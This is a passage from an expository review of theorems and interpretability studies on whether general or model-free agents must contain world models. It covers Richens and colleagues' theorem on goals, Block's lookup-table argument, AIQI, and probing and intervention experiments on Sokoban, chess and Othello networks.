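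The agent could have filled in this table without a model, by attempting each goal many times and storing only how often each first action led to success. In the earlier example with ten tries and a probability of 0.8, "at most 8" succeeds with probability 0.62. The agent needs about 40 attempts, or 400 tries of L, to have a 95% chance of ranking that one option correctly. A model-based agent could use the same 400 tries to estimate the probability of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.02, then work out the answer for every k. The model-free agent never stores how often L led to state 2, but its finished table still determines that frequency.

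"Model-free" here describes how the agent learned, while the theorem is about what the finished policy determines, so the theorem can apply to a model-free agent. Richens and colleagues are therefore right that a training method can't prevent a sufficiently general agent from containing a model. That doesn't mean the agent's designers have to build in a component for one.

### Whether the agent has learned what the outsider calculates

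The extraction procedure takes only the agent's policy as input and works unchanged in every environment that meets the theorem's conditions. Whoever runs it has to know what the goals mean and that the agent is competent, but needs no information about the particular environment, so the information about the environment's dynamics must come from the policy. Richens and colleagues contrast this with representation theorems, which show that an agent acts as if it had certain beliefs and preferences. Such a theorem might assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, although an agent can do that without learning anything about its environment.

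The agent need not have learned the information in its policy. A designer who knew the transition probabilities could have calculated all 100,000 answers and stored them. Coin tosses would almost never produce a table this good, so the information must have come from somewhere, but the proof holds whatever the source. If an agent was trained from scratch and nobody supplied the answers, it is reasonable to say that it learned them.

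"Learned a model" might also mean that the agent uses one to work out its choices. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* explains why behaviour can't show whether it does. Block imagined a machine that could hold a typed conversation of limited length using a stored list of every sensible conversation of that length. After each remark, it finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and types the next line. Block argued that this machine would not be intelligent even if its replies were as good as a person's, because the only intelligence involved would be that of the programmers who wrote the list.

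The table of 100,000 answers is like Block's machine, with goals in place of remarks. A planner could give exactly the same answers, so we can't tell the two apart using any theorem that starts from the answers. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they can't make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. Block's argument therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that the theorem doesn't prove the agent plans or understands.

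### The search for a theorem about structure

John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks for a theorem that would distinguish a planner from a table. It would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. The search process should be a part that receives a problem and returns a plan, and the world model should be a data structure that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Both should be largely separate from the rest of the system. Wentworth does not accept proofs of "behavioral equivalence", so the theorem on goals would not meet this standard.

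In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes an agent that might plan well without separating modelling from planning. It repeatedly samples a batch of possible world models and adjusts its plan slightly for each one, with larger adjustments for models that fit the data better. Flint argues that the plan would converge to the one an ordinary planner would choose. Unlike a lookup table, this agent uses models, but it never stores one that represents its overall beliefs, so someone searching its memory for a single world model wouldn't find one. Flint suggests that it would be more interesting to show that the most efficient version of such an agent has to keep modelling and planning apart.

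In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair says that any policy that performs well could have a version that is a giant lookup table, which in a sense has no structure. Altair suggests excluding tables by limiting the length of the policy's description, because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, while a program that computes the actions might be short.

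In the 20-state example, a limit of 20,000 bits would exclude the list of 100,000 answers but allow the 2,000 switching points, which amount to an estimate of the transition function. The agent still wouldn't need to plan, because it could answer by comparing k with a stored number. A table covering every goal up to the same depth of 101 would be impossible to store. By Cifuentes's estimate, there are so many of these goals that the number of digits in the total is itself about 3,000 digits long. An agent competent at all of them has to compute its answers from something much shorter. A transition function and a planner would do, but nobody has proved that every short description must contain them. Altair presents the idea as a research direction and doesn't yet state a precise conjecture.

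Altair's other suggestion is to test policies in a larger class of environments, where a finite table would run out of entries. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves a result of this kind for a sequence of ever larger environments, measuring performance as the sum of a policy's chances of success over all goals and starting states. A table policy lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes one default action for all others. In any single finite environment, a large enough table can come as close to optimal as you like. As the environments grow, however, most goals are missing from the table, so its performance grows no faster than that of always taking the default action.

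The theorem models a policy as a finite-state machine that reads its history and goal one symbol at a time. If the policy's performance grows faster than that of every agent that always takes the same action, the machine must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions. It must therefore treat infinitely many inputs alike because they share some pattern. This is much weaker than having a world model, since a machine that used only the last input symbol to choose its action would have the required loops. The comparison of growth rates is also coarse. If always taking the default action succeeds at 1% of the goals in every environment, its performance grows as fast as perfect performance by this measure, and the theorem then excludes no tables.

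### A Q-learner that retrains

A Q-learner can become good at one task after another if it gets new experience each time. Suppose a learner in the 20-state environment has one table of 100 entries and retrains it for each new goal state. An observer who copied the table after each of 20 goals would have 2,000 entries, which would normally give enough equations to work out the transition function and so provide a model of the environment. But the learner overwrites each table with the next, so it never has more than 100 of those entries at once and doesn't end up with a model itself.

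This learner doesn't meet the competence premise, because the theorems require the agent to do well as soon as it receives the task. For a learner that gets new data after a change, Richens and Everitt draw the weaker conclusion that the data from the original environment and all the changed ones must together be enough to identify the causal model. The agent need not have that knowledge before the change.

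Whether an agent can practically retrain depends on the task. Richens and colleagues say that an animal might have to succeed without repeated attempts because it risks dying. They also accept that where learning an accurate model beforehand isn't feasible, an agent will need to keep learning as it acts.

### AIQI, a general agent that predicts its own rewards

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that never stops learning and can handle far more environments than tabular Q-learning. The next observation and reward can depend on the agent's entire history, so the same situation may never occur twice and a table of states and actions would be useless. The best-known theoretical agent for this setting, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is model-based. It gives a weight to every environment in a large class, updates the weights using Bayes' rule, and plans with the resulting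 mixture.

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), uses the same kind of inference to predict its own rewards. For each available action, it predicts its total discounted reward over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally takes a random one. Its predictions come from a weighted mixture of predictors, each of which takes the history and an action and gives a probability for each range of total reward. Once AIQI observes the actual total, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the predictors that assigned that total a higher probability.

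The total for an action isn't known until H steps later, so AIQI can't add each total to its history immediately. Instead, it rotates through N mixtures, with N larger than H, and each mixture records a total only once every N steps. To get within 0.1 of optimal on a scale from 0 to 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, the proof allows a horizon of 66 steps, 1,000 ranges of reward, 104 mixtures and one random action per 1,000 steps.

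Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's predictions converge to its true expected rewards. Once these predictions are accurate, AIQI takes nearly the best action given how it will behave later. This is also true at every later step, so Kim and Lee can add up the small losses and show that its whole policy is close to optimal.

The proof assumes that each mixture contains a predictor that exactly predicts AIQI's rewards in the real environment. Those rewards depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the mixtures, so the assumption is circular. The assumption can hold if AIQI has access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. No computer can run that version, but Kim and Lee experimented with a computable approximation.

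The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because, at each point, it compares AIQI only with the best policy from there on. If some action led to a state with no further reward and no way out, AIQI's random exploration would eventually take it there. Every policy has zero value in that state, so AIQI would count as optimal.

The guarantee also covers only histories that AIQI itself produced. Suppose its history instead came from an agent that often opened a door but walked through it only one time in a hundred, earning a reward of 1 each time it did. AIQI would learn that opening the door is worth about 0.01 and might prefer a sure reward of 0.1. A model-based agent could combine what it knew about opening the door and walking through it. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this general way even when some policy would learn to act optimally from the same history.

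AIQI doesn't contradict the theorem on goals, because it pursues a single stream of rewards and may take any amount of time to learn. But suppose the environment regularly announced one of the goals from the proof and rewarded AIQI for achieving it. If the goals were short enough that discounting didn't make their rewards negligible, AIQI would eventually do nearly as well as possible on average over those goals. An outsider could then estimate the transition probabilities from its choices, much as in Nayebi's theorem about average regret, so AIQI would have acquired a recoverable world model by learning to predict its own rewards. One of its predictors might contain a simulation of the environment, since the proof doesn't restrict how predictors work internally.

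### Whether the goals are too close to the conclusion

Harwood and colleagues accept that the theorem on goals is valid but object to its assumptions. They argue that success at the theorem's goals is equivalent to modelling individual transition probabilities, and that this class of goals "feels unnatural". An agent that chooses correctly between "at most 35" and "more than 35" successes in 50 tries has in effect judged whether the transition's probability is below about 0.71. If it can do this for every transition and every threshold k, it isn't surprising that an outsider can recover the transition function.

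This is a fair description of the proof. The best reply is that other tasks reveal the same information. Richens and colleagues used a different set of goals in their experiment and expect that many other sets would work. Ordinary rewards can also be enough. Letcher and colleagues' results show that an outsider can recover the dynamics from Q-values for enough suitable rewards. Richens and Everitt's result requires only one ordinary utility function, as long as the environment changes in enough ways.

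Everyday choices can also reveal probabilities. Suppose the robot can either repair a machine or look for an engineer. The repair takes five steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9, so the whole repair succeeds with probability of about 0.59. If the chance of finding an engineer is 0.55 on one day and 0.65 on another, a good robot will attempt the repair on the first day and look for the engineer on the second. An outsider who knows those two chances can infer from the robot's choices that the repair succeeds with a probability between 0.55 and 0.65.

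But the outsider learns only the probability of the whole repair. If the five steps aren't equally reliable, the robot's choices don't show which one is likely to fail. To recover every transition separately, the outsider needs tasks that test each one by itself. An agent could be very useful without being good at all of those tasks, so the theorem's conclusion depends on a demanding definition of a general agent.

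### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 has a similar problem, because it requires too little of the regulator. It concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system to make the outcome as predictable as possible. Richens and colleagues point out that, under the theorem's conclusion, such a regulator's deterministic policy counts as a model of the system even if it chooses the same action in every state.

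A regulator that has to keep a room dark whatever the weather can always close the shutters. The outcome is then perfectly predictable, but the regulator's policy contains no information about the weather. Nayebi writes that constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires coordination over several steps. But in the three-state environment, always taking L is optimal over an unlimited number of steps, so constant policies don't fail at every long task. They fail when the agent has to pursue different goals that call for different actions.

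Wentworth's 2021 essay *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the theorem by giving the regulator many possible goals, in the form of games. The regulator first sees evidence about the system and stores something in memory. It then learns which game it has to play and must choose an action using only its memory and the description of the game. If every pair of different beliefs about the system requires different actions in at least one game, an optimal regulator's memory must distinguish between all of those beliefs, so it determines the probability of each state of the system given the evidence.

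Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on a barometer reading. If the only game is to keep the room dark, the regulator doesn't have to store anything. If it may later have to decide whether to pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, it has to store whether the chance was 0.3 or one of the higher values. If the price could also be 0.7, it has to distinguish all three. With enough possible prices, it has to distinguish any two probabilities.

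The repaired theorem recovers beliefs about the system's state, while the theorem on goals recovers the effects of actions. The repaired theorem also doesn't specify how the regulator stores those beliefs, so a table with one memory label for each barometer reading would satisfy it.

### The assumptions compared

The strength of each result depends on its family of tasks, and the families are large. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes than their theorem requires would still reveal part of the causal model. Nayebi also proves that even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, if L has just led from state 1 to state 3, R could have been certain to lead to state 2 that time, or certain to lead to state 3. The probabilities of 0.8 for L and 0.5 for R are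 consistent with both.

In the table, "worst case" means the agent must stay within the limit on every task, and "relearning" means learning from new experience after the task or environment changes. The table includes Kim and Lee's result for comparison, although it isn't a necessity theorem.

| Result | Tasks | Regret | Task announced? | Relearning allowed? | What an outsider can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
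| Conant and Ashby | One outcome to keep predictable | Optimal | One fixed task | No | A deterministic policy, possibly constant |
| Wentworth's repair | Many games about one system | Optimal | Yes, after the evidence | No | Probabilities of the system's states, from memory |
| Richens and colleagues | All goals up to a given depth | Worst case | Yes | No | Approximate transition function |
| Cifuentes | The same goals or a simpler set | Worst case | Yes | No | Approximate transition function, even for random policies |
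| Nayebi, state observed | Tests of every transition | Average | Yes | No | Transition function with a bound on the average error |
| Nayebi, state partly hidden | Bets on future observations | Average | Yes | No | Distinctions the memory must make; probabilities if there are lotteries |
| Lu and colleagues | Tests of one transition at a time | Worst case on those tests | Yes | No | Probabilities of certified transitions |
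| Richens and Everitt | One utility under all mixtures of local interventions | Worst case | Yes | No | Approximate causal model of what affects the utility |
| Yamin and colleagues, first theorem | Several goals in several environments | Worst case | The goal, but not the environment | Only through memory within an episode | A difference in memory between environments |
| Kim and Lee | One stream of rewards in any of many environments | Near-optimal eventually | No | Yes, continually | No recovery result |

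## What networks trained without a model turn out to contain

Researchers can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether it looks up its answers or works them out, but if the agent is a neural network, they can also examine its weights and activations. A model-free network has no built-in part for predicting next states, but training can still produce weights that compute where actions lead, because that is one way to earn reward.

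### Reading activations and changing them

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small function, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a variable, such as the position of a piece on a board, from those activations. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the variable.

Some of that accuracy can come from the probe, because it also learns from data. Suppose a network receives the state of the three-state environment as three numbers, with a 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. A linear probe with weights 0.8, 0 and 0 on those numbers gives the exact probability that L leads to state 2 from each state. This probe would work even on an untrained agent's input, because it learns the 0.8 from the researcher's data. Researchers therefore compare each probe with a baseline,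 such as a probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in general text, probes on a language model were no better than simple word frequencies at predicting the token (a word or part of a word) eight places ahead.

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. In one experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes at the end of a prompt predicted which animal a language model would name in its next sentence. The researchers then replaced the activations there with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model relied on these activations to choose the animal, it should have named the other one. The information the probes found didn't seem to have the causal effect on the later word that the paper requires for planning, and the researchers consider planning unlikely in this case.

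Replacing activations in this way is an intervention. Researchers can also set activations to zero (ablation) or add a vector to them (steering). If behaviour changes as predicted, it depends on the activations they altered. But this doesn't show that those activations predict anything about the environment. For example, raising a Q-table's entry for R from 3.91 to 5 makes the agent choose R, even though the table contains no prediction of the next state.

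Probing and intervention are more convincing together. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never receives the board as input, but linear probes can read the board from its activations. When researchers altered the board encoded in the activations and left the list of moves unchanged, the network's predicted moves shifted towards those that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network has a world model in the sense of a state representation, but it doesn't show that the network uses the board to look ahead.

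### Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC on these puzzles by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. Its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and it runs several rounds of computation before each move. They judged planning by the agent's behaviour, testing how well it generalised to new levels, how little data it needed, and whether extra thinking time helped. DRC had many of the characteristics they expected of a planner. According to a later summary of that work, feeding DRC the first observation ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might behave the same way.

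In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a DRC agent trained on 250 million transitions. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as an option for both. Each probe had 160 parameters and took as input only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

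These routes changed as the agent computed. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation. In some levels, a longer route replaced an early one that ran into an obstacle. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time.

To test whether the routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for a direction where the long route began. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with adding random vectors of similar size.

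| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors also worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, so the probe vectors' success rates mean little without that comparison. The probe vectors did better in every condition, with the smallest margin for boxes in the first layer.

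Bush and colleagues call this planning because the agent forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Their definition deliberately leaves out the usual requirement of an explicit world model. Their evidence supports a planning component, but the variables they probed describe only what will happen if the agent follows its own plan. Like the successor representation of a single policy, these variables don't describe what would happen if the agent acted differently, such as where a box would go if the agent pushed it another way.

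Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of the missing information in the weights of another DRC network. The network has three layers, and each layer's memory consists of 32 grids of numbers, called channels. In many channels, a high number on a square means that the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction from there. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as storing such paths. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%.

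The weights connecting these channels extend a path one square at a time. If the "push right" channel is active at a box's square, one set of weights passes some of that activity to the square on the right, where the box would land, and then to the next square. Another set extends paths backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which stop the path and can spread back along it until a different route replaces it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model, because they encode how each move changes a position and suppress impossible moves.

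This is the best evidence here that model-free training can produce a planning component that uses transition information. The same weights apply to every square, so they cover pushes the agent won't make as well as those it will. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They also found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained independently. But they describe only some components of a transition model and don't measure the error of a complete one, so they haven't shown that the agent has a world model in the sense of an approximate transition function with bounded error.

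For box movements, changing the channels directly made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when using probe vectors. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, which helps prediction but not control.

The path activations also resemble Q-values, since they carry positive and negative information along a route and help to choose between actions. But they don't fall as a route gets longer, even though the agent loses reward with every step. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first.

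A Q-table couldn't do this job. A level with 30 open squares and four identical boxes has 712,530 arrangements of the boxes and the agent, so a table covering four moves per arrangement would need about 2.9 million entries, and each new level would need its own table. DRC uses the same weights for every level, and the rule for pushing a box never changes. DRC's grid-shaped memory makes such a local rule easy to learn, so the result may not carry over to less specialised designs. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

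### Chess without search

Chess programs usually search through possible moves, but some networks play well without search. Ruoss and others (2024), in *Grandmaster-level chess without search*, trained one on position evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines search with a policy network, which takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Without search, this policy network plays at least as well as the network Ruoss and others trained.

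In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that Leela's network represents later moves. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In each solution, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. Leela's network has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position.

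Replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

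Other parts of the network follow the movement patterns of knights, bishops or rooks. When the researchers stopped those parts from carrying information out of the third move's square, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that the network computes what a piece could do after the third move. However, the network didn't have to learn all the rules, because Leela's input already encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, and a final step removes illegal moves.

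How far ahead the network looks depends on the position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, though probes for the seventh were only modestly accurate. The connection that Jenner and colleagues identified belongs to a part of the network that matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other puzzles. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but replacing activations on the squares where those replies landed had no significant direct effect. Cruz also reports that the network takes account of alternative lines of play, since disrupting the squares for one line often led it to choose the other.

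Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong. They applied its final stage to earlier layers to see which move each layer would have chosen. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer would have chosen the right move, but the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the puzzles it got wrong. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interfering with the network's representation of that move still made the right first move less likely.

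Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of these puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000, the same steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved. When they ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the failed puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training objective wasn't the cause.

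Someone who saw only the final moves would conclude that the network hadn't found these solutions, so there is a practical limit to what we can infer about a network's contents from its choices. The chess experiments are evidence for a partial planning component, but they don't recover a transition function. They also don't show a learned state representation in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, because the network is given the board as input.

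The chess networks are also weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent about training without a model. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search that uses the rules of chess, and Stockfish's evaluations come from a search too. These networks may have learned to look ahead by imitating programs that do, whereas DRC learned only from its own experience and rewards.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

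A network can predict well without keeping track of the state. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into seven columns, each six squares high. A predictor with no record of the board could always list all seven columns as legal and make no mistakes in the first six moves of any game, because filling a column takes six pieces.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and others, 2024) proposes two tests, and such a predictor can't pass both. The first checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The second checks whether it distinguishes two histories that lead to states with different allowed continuations. The Connect Four predictor passes the first test and fails the second, because it allows another piece in column 1 whether or not that column is full.

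They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but they often failed the tests, and the map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist. Many of their routes failed after forced detours. Networks trained on random routes did better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random routes cover more of the possible turns.

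In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best fit those predictions changed with the sample of data.

These results are evidence against an accurate, general transition function in those networks. They don't contradict the theorem on goals, because continuing a typical journey is a much narrower task than pursuing every goal the theorem requires. They also don't rule out a partial state representation, since a network could track its position well on common routes and poorly elsewhere. The orbit experiment is harder to interpret because a network can predict positions accurately without calculating forces. The experiment therefore tests whether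 the network learned a particular explanation of the motion, as well as whether it predicts the motion.

### World models offered as tools

Related work gives an agent a simulator and tests whether it helps. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that take both images and text. In four tasks, including Sokoban and a simulated robot arm, the agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. The table gives results for four of the models, averaged over the tasks.

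| Model | Success without the simulator | Success with it | Share of cases where the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | almost 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 22% |

Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. Making the agents simulate each action before taking it reduced success further. Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated actions or kept replanning without making progress. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, perhaps because agents that were already confused called it more. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

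Because the simulator in these tasks made accurate predictions, the failures show that an agent needs more than a transition function to plan. It also has to decide what to simulate and how to use the results. But whether an agent uses an outside simulator doesn't reveal whether it has learned a world model in any of the three senses. An agent might ignore the simulator because its internal model is good enough, or because it has no model and doesn't know what to simulate.

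Other ways of using a simulator may work better. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that accurate text-based world models help agents by checking risky actions before the agents take them and by generating extra training data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem on goals as proof that general agents must have learned a world model, but it also trains a separate language model to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web browsers and phones. Training a separate simulator is compatible with the theorem, which doesn't show that an agent can consult the model it contains.

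### Extracting a model from a large agent

The extraction procedure from the theorem on goals could in principle test a trained network for a world model without examining its internals. The published tests, by Richens and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, used small environments and model-based agents, not large networks trained without a model.

The Sokoban and chess networks are poor candidates for applying the theorem. Neither accepts a goal as input, and the theorem requires a route from every state to every other, but both games have moves that can't be undone. Size is also a problem, since the Sokoban level with 712,530 arrangements has about two trillion transition probabilities, although an outsider who knew that a push moves only nearby objects could skip nearly all of them.

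Agents built on language models are more suitable because they accept goals in words. Lu and colleagues note that many tasks described in ordinary language behave like rules about what must happen and when. A researcher could let such an agent explore a small environment, extract the agent's implied probabilities and compare them with the true ones. With access to the activations, the researcher could then alter any internal estimate of a probability and see whether the extracted value changed.
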